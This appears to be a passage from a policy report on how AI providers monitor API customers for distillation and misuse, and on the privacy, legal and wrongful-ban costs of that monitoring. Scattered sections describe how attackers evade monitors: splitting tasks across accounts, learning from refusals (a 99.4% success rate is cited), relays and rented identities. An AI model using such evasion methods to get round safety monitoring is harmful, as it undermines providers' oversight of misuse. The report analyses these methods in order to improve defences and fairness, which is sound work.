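These retention periods make false positives a privacy problem as well as an access problem. If a provider with Anthropic's terms wrongly flags 1,000 legitimate conversations a day (0.1% of a million) and keeps each for the full two years, it will eventually hold 730,000 conversations that it would otherwise have deleted after a month. Reviewers also have the most reason to read conversations that have been flagged.

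Some customers get zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after responding. OpenAI requires these customers to get approval first and to take responsibility for making sure their own users follow the rules. Google's cloud platform offered a similar arrangement in 2025, though customers had to turn off caching and sometimes apply for an exemption from abuse logging.

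Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. Some features, such as stored files and batches of requests, still save data, and caching can leave encrypted traces of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it. Anthropic can store inputs and outputs when it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

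A provider still holds account data for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes account details, billing information and usage statistics. A provider can therefore notice that forty accounts share a card. If it also logs when each request starts and ends, it can use the timing methods described earlier without storing the content of the requests. But it loses the ability to compare old questions, which matters most when an operator has left no other link between its accounts.

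That loss may be fairly small for distillation, because a new fraudulent account is unlikely to have a negotiated privacy agreement. The gap is bigger for approved customers with many users of their own. If a company resells a model inside its app, one of its users could run a distillation campaign there, and the provider would have no stored text to examine.

### Stricter terms for the most capable models

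Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule mainly affected organisations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can compare many requests. It also mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

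By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. These measures protect privacy, but a bank that has promised its clients never to let a supplier store their data breaks that promise once the data is stored, even if nobody reads it.

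The rule also applies when customers use the models through cloud platforms. Anthropic says that data from Amazon Bedrock stays in AWS, Amazon's cloud, and that data from Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. But AWS's *Data retention* says that to use certain models, customers must choose a setting that instructs AWS to retain their data and share it with the model's provider. It gives Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model that is unavailable under the default setting. The two descriptions could both be true if Anthropic's systems examine the data inside AWS, or if AWS shares only part of it. Either way, Amazon's general promise not to share customers' text with a model's developer now has an exception for some of the models that customers most want.

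OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls. An automated system reads the text and sends OpenAI an alert containing only a category and a severity. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

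In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Anthropic and OpenAI differ over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to keep only the alert and leave the evidence with the customer. OpenAI's approach protects customers from curious employees at the provider, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. If an alert wrongly flags a hospital for planning a cyberattack, OpenAI can't read the requests and see that they came from the hospital's own security team. The hospital has to find the requests and decide whether it may send them, and a customer that really is planning an attack has a reason to withhold them.

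It is also unclear how well this works across customers. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks that a single request doesn't show. But if each customer's text stays in its own storage, some information has to leave it before a system can compare two customers, and the August announcement doesn't specify what. A system that examined one customer at a time would catch a careless attacker inside a large company but miss a task split between two companies.

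Anthropic has since moved towards the same design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes designations up to 9 November 2026, describes a phased rollout from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, including in response to misuse.

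OpenAI's November terms also let it withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer's use of a model after giving written notice. In one version, OpenAI keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. In a stricter version, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. A customer can therefore lose zero data retention because its behaviour looks suspicious.

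#### Can customers check that nobody is reading?

Customers can check some of a provider's privacy claims if the monitoring software runs in hardware that protects its memory, like the hardware used to guard model weights. Such hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. If outside experts have examined that code and found that it releases only an alert, the customer doesn't have to rely on the provider's assurance that nothing else is released.

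Meta uses this kind of hardware to run AI features on WhatsApp messages (*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025). Trail of Bits audited the system and found a flaw that could have exposed messages or encryption keys while the attestation still looked valid. According to its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed the flaw, and similar tampering would now change the attestation. The audit is a good argument for outside checks and against treating an attestation as proof.

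The hardware also can't determine what happens after an alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its monitor often to keep up with attackers, and somebody has to inspect the new code each time.

### Studying groups instead of people

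A provider can often learn what is happening on its service without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in several steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
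3. Claude gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person, and analysts see what is left.

In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

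The minimum group size protects people by hiding rare subjects from analysts, such as one person's questions about an unusual illness. It can also hide a small campaign. With a minimum of 100 accounts, for example, analysts would not see a decomposition attack spread over eight. The minimum also gives little protection when everyone in a group shares the same secret. If 200 employees of one company ask about an unannounced merger, a description of the group could reveal the merger without naming any of them.

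For safety work, Anthropic lets authorised staff trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. It found a network of automated accounts this way, producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, but the overall pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It also used Clio to find people reselling access to Claude. These investigations covered its chat service and some API traffic, but excluded certain customers, including some with zero data retention.

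Clio offers two levels of privacy. A researcher studying how people use Claude sees only descriptions of large groups, while an investigator can identify the customers. A provider needs the second kind of access to enforce its rules, because it must identify a customer before it can ban them.

Anthropic later used Clio for public reports on how people use AI at work. In 2025 it also described a way to monitor agents that operate computers, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. This can expose click farms and other schemes that are hard to recognise from one session.

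Google published a design with stronger guarantees in October 2025. If users of its Recorder app opt in, their encrypted transcripts go to protected hardware, where a small model sorts them. The parts that affect privacy are open source, and outsiders can rebuild the software and compare it with the attestation, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). Google also adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy.

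The noise makes it hard to tell from the results whether any one person took part. In the simplest form, the provider publishes

count + noise of average size 1/*ε*,

where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. Adding or removing one account can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, the noise averages two accounts and the factor is about 1.65. The earlier campaign of 1,000 accounts asking about tax law would still be obvious, because a count of 998 or 1,003 tells the provider the same thing. One person's question would vanish in the noise.

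A provider could thus notice a large campaign in a single week while keeping strong privacy for everyone, but the guarantee weakens with repetition. If an account counts towards the total every week, the simplest calculation adds up the weekly values of *ε*, which gives 26 after a year. At that value, including the account could change the probability of a result by a factor of e²⁶, or about 200 billion, so the guarantee is meaningless. Once the provider has noticed the campaign, it also needs a list of the accounts involved, which differential privacy is meant to hide.

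### When a court asks for the logs

A court can order a provider to keep logs that it has promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the newspaper. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, and OpenAI objected that keeping logs indefinitely raised privacy, security and regulatory concerns, as *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures* (2026) notes.

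The order applied to API customers and most ChatGPT users. It didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI said its obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep what it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

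An abuse-monitoring log can end up as evidence in a lawsuit, which neither the provider nor the customer intended. Deleting text after 30 days reduces how much a later court order can cover, but it doesn't protect text the provider still has when the order arrives. If the logs are kept in the customer's own storage, the customer receives the demand instead. For example, a bank that keeps two years of prompts for a safety monitor may have to hand them over in its own lawsuits.

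### What a refusal can reveal

A monitor that remembers everyone's requests can leak information about one customer to another, even if nobody breaks into the logs. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2024). Some of the filters they studied protect image classifiers by rejecting any query that closely resembles an earlier one, since attackers tend to send many near-copies. An outsider can check whether someone has submitted a certain picture by submitting it too. If the filter rejects it on the first try, somebody has probably sent it before.

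The monitors for split tasks are less exposed, because they don't reject a request just for resembling another. But the monitor that Brown and colleagues built becomes more likely to flag a conversation as related ones accumulate in its cluster. Suppose engineers at a company quietly investigating a weakness in an industrial controller have sent dozens of questions that the monitor rates as borderline. A competitor who asks a similar question and gets an unexpected refusal might guess that others are working on the same thing. The competitor wouldn't know who, and the refusal could have other causes, so this leak is much weaker than the one in the image filters. Nobody appears to have measured it for a commercial language model.

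A provider could reduce the leak by adding some randomness to its decisions, or by reviewing a suspicious request afterwards instead of refusing it. Delayed review may let a cyberattack finish, but it also improves security by making it harder for attackers to learn from refusals. When Sun and colleagues let a simulated attacker retry and learn only from which requests were blocked, it succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that didn't adapt.

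### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to monitor customers for abuse, but it limits what personal data they collect and how they use it. Personal data is information about people. It includes an employee's name, email address and working hours, and anything the employee writes about a patient or client, but not a company pricing formula the employee types in.

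The purpose limitation rule requires a provider to say why it collects personal data and bars it from using the data for an incompatible purpose. If it keeps logs to catch distillers, its sales team shouldn't use them to find customers who are thinking of leaving. The data minimisation rule limits collection to what the purpose requires. If a monitor works nearly as well with running totals as with full conversations, the provider will find it harder to justify keeping the conversations, though it can reasonably answer that reviewers need the text to clear innocent people.

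Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for monitoring and will usually rely on its "legitimate interests". The regulation's introductory text recognises fraud prevention and network security as such interests, but the provider must weigh them against the interests of the people it monitors. Stopping cyberattacks is a strong interest, but protecting a model from commercial imitation is a weaker reason to keep people's medical questions, even though the same log may serve both purposes.

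The GDPR complicates the monitoring of business customers because it distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. OpenAI acts as a processor for its API customers, and its *Data processing addendum* (2024) includes "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" in that service. This description fits protecting a customer from its own misbehaving users better than it fits comparing that customer's prompts with an unrelated customer's to find out who is copying OpenAI's model. Under the GDPR, a processor that chooses its own purposes counts as a controller and takes on a controller's duties.

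The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Closing the account of a freelancer who can't work without it might qualify, but a one-hour usage cap probably wouldn't. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that a contract makes necessary, but even then the person can usually ask for human review and contest the decision. Suspending a large company's account may not count as a decision about a person, so the employees who lose access may have no such right.

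Sharing suspicions about customers with other companies can increase a provider's legal risk. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which involved a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a provider that sends its competitors a "probable distiller" score might be responsible for the decision when they automatically refuse the customer. This is another reason to send evidence and let the recipient judge it.

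Disguising the shared data helps only a little. A provider can replace an email address with a hash, a scrambled code that is hard to reverse. But another provider with the same customer can hash its own copy of the address and find the match. Providers share hashes to make this matching possible, but it means the hash still identifies someone. Network addresses can be personal data too. A long prompt template that appears in 500 accounts is safer to share, provided it doesn't contain a client's name.

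### Limiting accounts without naming people

With anonymous credentials, a provider could make it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts and still not learn who each customer is. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a limited number of digital tokens. The person uses up one token for each account they open. The provider can tell that the token is genuine, but neither the provider nor the issuer can tell whose it was.

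This sounds impossible, since the issuer has to sign the token without being able to recognise it later. A blind signature does it by multiplying the token by a secret number before the issuer sees it. Here is an example with very small numbers, in which every result is the remainder after dividing by 33:

1. The customer chooses the token 5 and the secret number 2, then sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
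2. The issuer signs by raising the number to its private power, which is 7. The result is 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The customer divides by the secret number and gets 14, the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The provider checks the signature with the issuer's public power, which is 3. Since 14³ leaves 5, the token is genuine.

The issuer saw only 7, and the provider sees only 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private power.

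According to sysdesign-wiki, WhatsApp's private AI system already uses anonymous credentials, which let Meta's servers confirm that a request comes from a legitimate user without connecting it to that user. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in *Personhood credentials* (2024), in which an issuer gives each person only one credential and websites use it to limit how many accounts that person opens.

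Complete anonymity would prevent an API provider from enforcing even a simple per-account limit. If every request came with only a fresh token, the provider couldn't tell that two requests came from the same customer. A stable pseudonym works better. The customer's software combines a secret key with the provider's name to produce a code that is always the same at that provider and different everywhere else. The provider can then count a customer's requests, and a ban still applies if the customer comes back. Two providers can't use the codes to discover that they have the same customer. This protects the customer's privacy but also makes it harder to trace a campaign across companies.

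The limit of three accounts per person would make a campaign more expensive but not impossible. A pool of 5,000 accounts, about the size of Alibaba's first, would need nearly 1,700 people. If an operator could rent each person's credentials for $20, the total would be about $33,000, which is not much for a large laboratory. Sun and colleagues list a cost for fresh identities among the measures that could help against split tasks. But a split task may need only four accounts, so the attacker would have to find just one accomplice.

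Relays would remain a problem, because one person with a valid credential can forward requests for hundreds of others. Companies would also be a problem, because they aren't people and have good reasons to run many accounts. Payment may undo the anonymity, since most customers pay with a card in their name. And someone has to check each person at the start, which moves the sensitive records from the AI provider to the issuer and excludes anyone the issuer can't or won't verify.

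## Who loses access, and how can wrongful blocking be reduced?

When a campaign is rare, as in the earlier example, most flagged accounts can belong to honest customers even if the detector is good. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 500 of which are colluding in a distillation campaign. A detector that catches 90% of the colluding accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones would flag 450 colluding accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about 31% of its flags would be correct.

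A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. The odds that a flagged account is colluding start at 450 to 1,000, or 0.45 to 1. A new signal changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of colluding accounts with the signal) / (share of legitimate accounts with the signal).

Suppose the signal is a payment card shared by several flagged accounts, and that 80% of the colluding accounts show it but only 5% of the legitimate ones do. The odds that a flagged account with this signal is colluding rise 16-fold to 7.2 to 1, so about 88% of the accounts still flagged are colluding. A human reviewer can then check those accounts. In the table, we assume that the reviewer clears 80% of the legitimate accounts and mistakenly clears 5% of the colluding ones.

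| Evidence | Colluding accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Detector and an independent signal | 360 | 50 | 88% |
| Detector, independent signal and human review | 342 | 10 | 97% |
| Detector and a signal that honest teams often share | 360 | 400 | 47% |

With the extra checks, 158 colluding accounts escape, compared with 50 when the provider uses the detector alone. But the checks make human review practical. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 410 accounts takes about 68 hours, while reviewing all 1,450 would take about 242.

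In the last row, the signals overlap. If the detector looks for similar prompts, many of the legitimate accounts it flags may belong to colleagues, who often also share a company card. When 40% of the flagged legitimate accounts share a card, more than half of the remaining flags are still wrong.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also an average. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts belong to people whose work looks like distillation, and those accounts receive 900 of the 1,000 false flags. Their false positive rate is 9%, compared with about 0.01% for everyone else.

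### Who resembles an attacker?

People who build benchmarks can look like distillers because they send standard sets of difficult questions and save the answers. Khilar's query monitor raised an alarm for a legitimate benchmark run as often as for a plain distillation campaign. Safety researchers may look even more suspicious. Someone testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests will send dozens of variants of a prompt that the provider wants to block, and someone studying how models reason may ask for the same transcripts that distillers want.

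A large company might have a separate API key for each product, send the same templates through all of them, and switch keys when one reaches its limit. A legitimate reseller mixes requests from many customers, and all of them can lose access because of what one did. People on a university network or a VPN share an IP address with strangers. A traveller can appear to have moved to a country where the provider doesn't offer its service.

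New customers also face extra restrictions. Anthropic first applied its limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation to new accounts, where *Preserved thinking* reports the most distillation-related abuse. For its later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, it extended the limits to all API accounts, which is fairer to newcomers but inconveniences more people.

### Mistakes on record

Anthropic's suspension of Belo is one of the clearer cases of wrongful blocking, since Anthropic apologised for it. OpenAI has also admitted a mistake in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work. It removed some individuals' access after correcting a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Some may not have qualified in the first place, but those who did had to reapply because of OpenAI's error.

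Complaints on social media are less reliable. BleepingComputer reported that, according to Anthropic, a widely shared notice telling a Claude user they had been banned and reported to the authorities was fake.

Anthropic also publishes figures on bans and appeals. The table combines those in Anthropic (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with late-2025 figures that the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces. The figures cover bans for every reason, so distillation may account for only a small part of the bans.

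| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of its bans. The share of bans that were wrong could be much higher, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably a large overestimate, since someone who creates thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users don't appeal either, and Anthropic may have rejected some appeals that deserved to succeed.

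The success rate for appeals roughly tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become better at recognising its mistakes when people appealed, but these totals aren't enough to tell which.

### Proving who you are

A provider can ask suspicious or ambitious customers to prove their identity. OpenAI introduced verification for organisations using its API in April 2025, in order to unlock advanced models and other features, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now distinguishes between two checks, and a customer may need to pass either or both:

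- For a business check, the customer supplies the organisation's legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number.
- For an identity check, a person supplies a physical government ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

Passing doesn't give a customer access to every model, since some need separate approval. A customer who fails can usually keep the access they already had, so failing is much less severe than a ban.

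Some honest people can't pass identity verification. OpenAI rejects expired documents, photocopies and digital IDs, so someone whose passport is being renewed may have to wait. Others fail because of how the process works. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and wouldn't let the developer try again with a passport. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photograph of the physical document, and then found that verification was no longer available to the organisation.

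A single attempt can therefore matter a great deal, and applicants don't always know whether they qualify. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum discussion about Russian IDs, the best advice anyone offered was to try. OpenAI doesn't support API use in Russia, but that doesn't settle whether a Russian citizen who lives in Germany and has no other passport qualifies.

Anthropic uses the company Persona for identity checks, which require a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people get several attempts, can use a different government ID, and can contact Anthropic through a form if they still fail. OpenAI won't manually override a result or give further details about it, though some customers can retry or appeal. Letting people correct ordinary mistakes seems an easy improvement, since a bad photograph is poor evidence of fraud.

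Verification makes it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, but an operator can still rent other people's identities, as with anonymous credentials. A selfie check makes a stolen photograph of a passport less useful, but it doesn't stop the passport's owner from taking the selfie and handing over the account. Verification also establishes who opened an account, while the provider wants to know who receives the answers. An employee with a genuine passport and job can still forward the answers to someone else.

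### Trusted access for security work

Some customers need help with tasks that providers usually refuse, such as testing whether a flaw lets someone break into a network. Under trusted access, a provider checks these customers and relaxes its safeguards for them. OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic has three levels, which it explains in *Cyber Verification Program*.

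| Level | Who can apply | Main demands | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: a paid plan, an ID check and a physical security key for signing in | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI's review of the organisation and its planned use | Fewer refusals on more capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra; some specialised cyber models |
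| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; secure sign-in | Malware analysis, incident response and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Staff background checks, controlled devices and evidence of security testing | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |

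These programmes can reduce wrongful blocking quickly. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and that the company approved the researcher within three hours. This is only one case, and the newsletter suggests that the company was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation. A beginner, or someone whose employer keeps all its work secret, might have had more trouble getting approved.

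Self-employed specialists are at a disadvantage. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without certain recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Someone who has tested banks' security alone for 20 years would not qualify because they have no second certified tester. Individuals can't apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red either, though the company says a few may have access as exceptions.

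OpenAI doesn't admit anyone under 18 to Daybreak and doesn't offer it in every region. Under the security requirements, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. Anthropic normally requires participants to accept data retention, so a customer may have to choose between privacy and fewer refusals.

Both companies warn approved customers that some permitted work may still be blocked. In an email to one customer, Anthropic (2026) points to a form for reporting suspected false positives, which a team uses to review each block and improve the safeguards. This is better than a general account appeal because the provider can examine the request and correct the filter for everyone.

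A list of verified customers can also help a monitor that looks for split tasks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a provider that recognised stable groups of honest customers could stop split attacks while blocking far fewer harmless requests. Trusted access is a practical way to identify these groups.

The same list is attractive to attackers. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days and will stop accepting keys altogether from 15 December 2026, which makes stolen credentials less useful. Both companies prohibit customers from simply reselling the access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that identity and professional checks won't prevent all misuse, so the provider has to keep monitoring people after approving them.

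### Barring regions and owners

Anthropic excludes customers by region whether or not it suspects them individually. In September 2025, it extended its regional ban to companies controlled from places such as China, wherever the companies operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes any company in which businesses headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A design studio in Singapore would lose access if a Chinese retailer owned 60% of it, even if nobody at the studio had ever trained a model.

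Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. This argument applies even if the studio has shown no sign of misbehaviour. The studio also has little basis for an appeal, because Anthropic hasn't made a factual mistake about it. A company that has recently changed owners has a better case if it can show who owns it now.

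The rule may have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes that Chinese companies are using a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls, so a rule based only on location wasn't enough.

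But ownership is harder to check when customers lie about it. The campaigns Anthropic described in 2026 came after the change, and their operators used relays and false names. An openly Chinese-owned company loses access at once, while a laboratory that hides behind a relay may keep it for months. The rule still has some use against such a laboratory, because once Anthropic identifies the owner, it can close the accounts without proving distillation.

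### Security or protection from competitors?

Providers usually ban using a model's answers to build a competing model. The ban protects their revenue as well as their security, and the two purposes are hard to separate. In its announcement about ownership, Anthropic warned that Chinese-controlled companies might help military and intelligence services, and that they could use distillation to compete with American technology companies.

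There is a reasonable case for the restriction. If anyone could buy a few million answers and train a cheap substitute, a provider would have less reason to spend billions on a better model. It might also keep its best models for its own use, and customers who had done nothing wrong would lose access. The safety concern about student models without safeguards also applies to the ones competitors build.

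Such a term can cover too much. Suppose a small company uses 1,000 answers to train a model that sorts its customers' emails. It no longer needs to pay for API requests to do that job, so in a sense its model competes with the provider's. A provider could also use its security monitoring to find promising start-ups and cut them off. Those start-ups could turn to a model with published weights, but it might not be good enough for their purpose, and other leading providers might have the same restriction.

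Critics who accuse AI companies of double standards can point to Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In 2023 the company had told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was fair partly because it "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A distilled model could well reduce sales of the model it copies, so Anthropic can object to distillation without contradicting itself. Authors who expect AI-written books to compete with their own may find this argument less persuasive.

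Calling distillation "theft" also overstates providers' legal position. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed against distillation as the companies describe it, and the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms. Using false identities or other ways around access controls raises a more serious legal question.

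That distinction helps determine how quickly to act. If a provider discovers 5,000 accounts under false names, it has good reason to close them whether or not their operator is a competitor. But if an identified company openly trains a small model on answers from its own account, the provider may have a valid contractual complaint, yet it could send a warning, give the company a week to reply, and let it export its data before ending the contract.

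### Notice, reasons and appeals

A customer can't correct a mistake without knowing what the provider thinks happened. Belo, for example, couldn't easily show that it had followed the rules, because Anthropic's notice didn't specify which rule it was accused of breaking. Providers have a reason to be vague, because attackers could use an exact explanation to learn which signal to avoid. But a provider could name the rule, the date and the accounts involved without explaining how it detected the activity. An insurer told "We believe these 40 accounts are reselling access" could respond to that claim, and the notice would reveal little about how the provider linked the accounts.

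Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users who think a ban was wrong to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. People with Free, Pro, Max or Ultra accounts can also export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy. This reduces the harm of a mistaken ban while they wait for an answer. A business might need more, such as a few days of limited access to move its work to another provider.

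The 42,000 successful appeals to Anthropic are decent evidence that appeals correct real mistakes. We can't tell from them how many mistakes Anthropic missed, because it reviewed its own decisions. No AI Lockout is a campaign group, but its requests to providers are modest. It asks for a real review, a reason and a way to regain access.

Evidence from social media gives some support for independent review. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that an independent body overturned decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three quarters of its rulings between November 2024 and August 2025. That figure exaggerates how often the platforms were wrong, because the body also ruled for the user when a platform didn't send it the disputed content. People with strong cases may also be more likely to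 complain.

Outside review would be harder for an API because the evidence against one customer might include other customers' prompts and payment details, which the reviewer would need to see in confidence. The provider could limit the cost by offering outside review only for serious decisions, such as permanently banning a company.

### Protecting researchers

A provider could let people register evaluation accounts before a test. A researcher would list the accounts, dates and questions, and the provider would configure its monitor to account for them. This would address the false alarms that benchmarks caused in Khilar's tests, although Khilar didn't test registration.

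A distiller might register too, so the provider would need to limit how many answers each project can collect. With a cap of 50,000, for example, most benchmark runs could finish, but a distiller who wanted ten million answers would need 200 approvals. Registration would also make testing less independent, because a provider that knows which accounts are testing its model could treat them better than ordinary customers or refuse to register a critic.

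Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. They asked AI companies to make two such promises:

- A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits if the researchers followed rules for disclosing what they found.
- A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension, with independent organisations such as universities helping to decide who qualifies.

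The legal promise alone wouldn't be enough, because a provider can end a research project without going to court by closing the researcher's account. The technical promise is harder to keep because an automated monitor acts before anyone knows a researcher's motives. The provider would need either to register researchers or to offer a fast appeal.

Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to send a report to every company whose systems have the same flaw. The last of these would help when researchers find a weakness in several providers' models, as happened with the extraction of reasoning transcripts in July 2026.

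Companies have mostly offered narrower arrangements. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited experienced testers to look for ways around its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Invited testers know the company wants the work done, but the company chooses who takes part and what they test. Approval under Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't protect a researcher who tests the biology safeguards without an invitation.

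### Publishing error rates

Customers and researchers could judge a monitor much better if providers published its precision, the share of flags that are right, as well as its false positive rate. In the invented example, the monitor had a false positive rate of just 0.1% and caught 90% of the campaign's accounts (its recall), but its precision was only 31%.

Large online platforms in the European Union already publish indicators of this kind. Their reports for the second half of 2025 include precision and recall for automated detection (Maynard, *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*). The reports follow a common template under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of its Claude.ai chat service, so it doesn't give API customers the same information about distillation monitoring.

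A provider can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts. In the invented example, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true figure, provided the reviewers were right. To estimate recall, the provider can plant test campaigns, as researchers do, and count how many of their accounts the monitor flags. It should also publish separate error rates for groups such as researchers, resellers and new customers.
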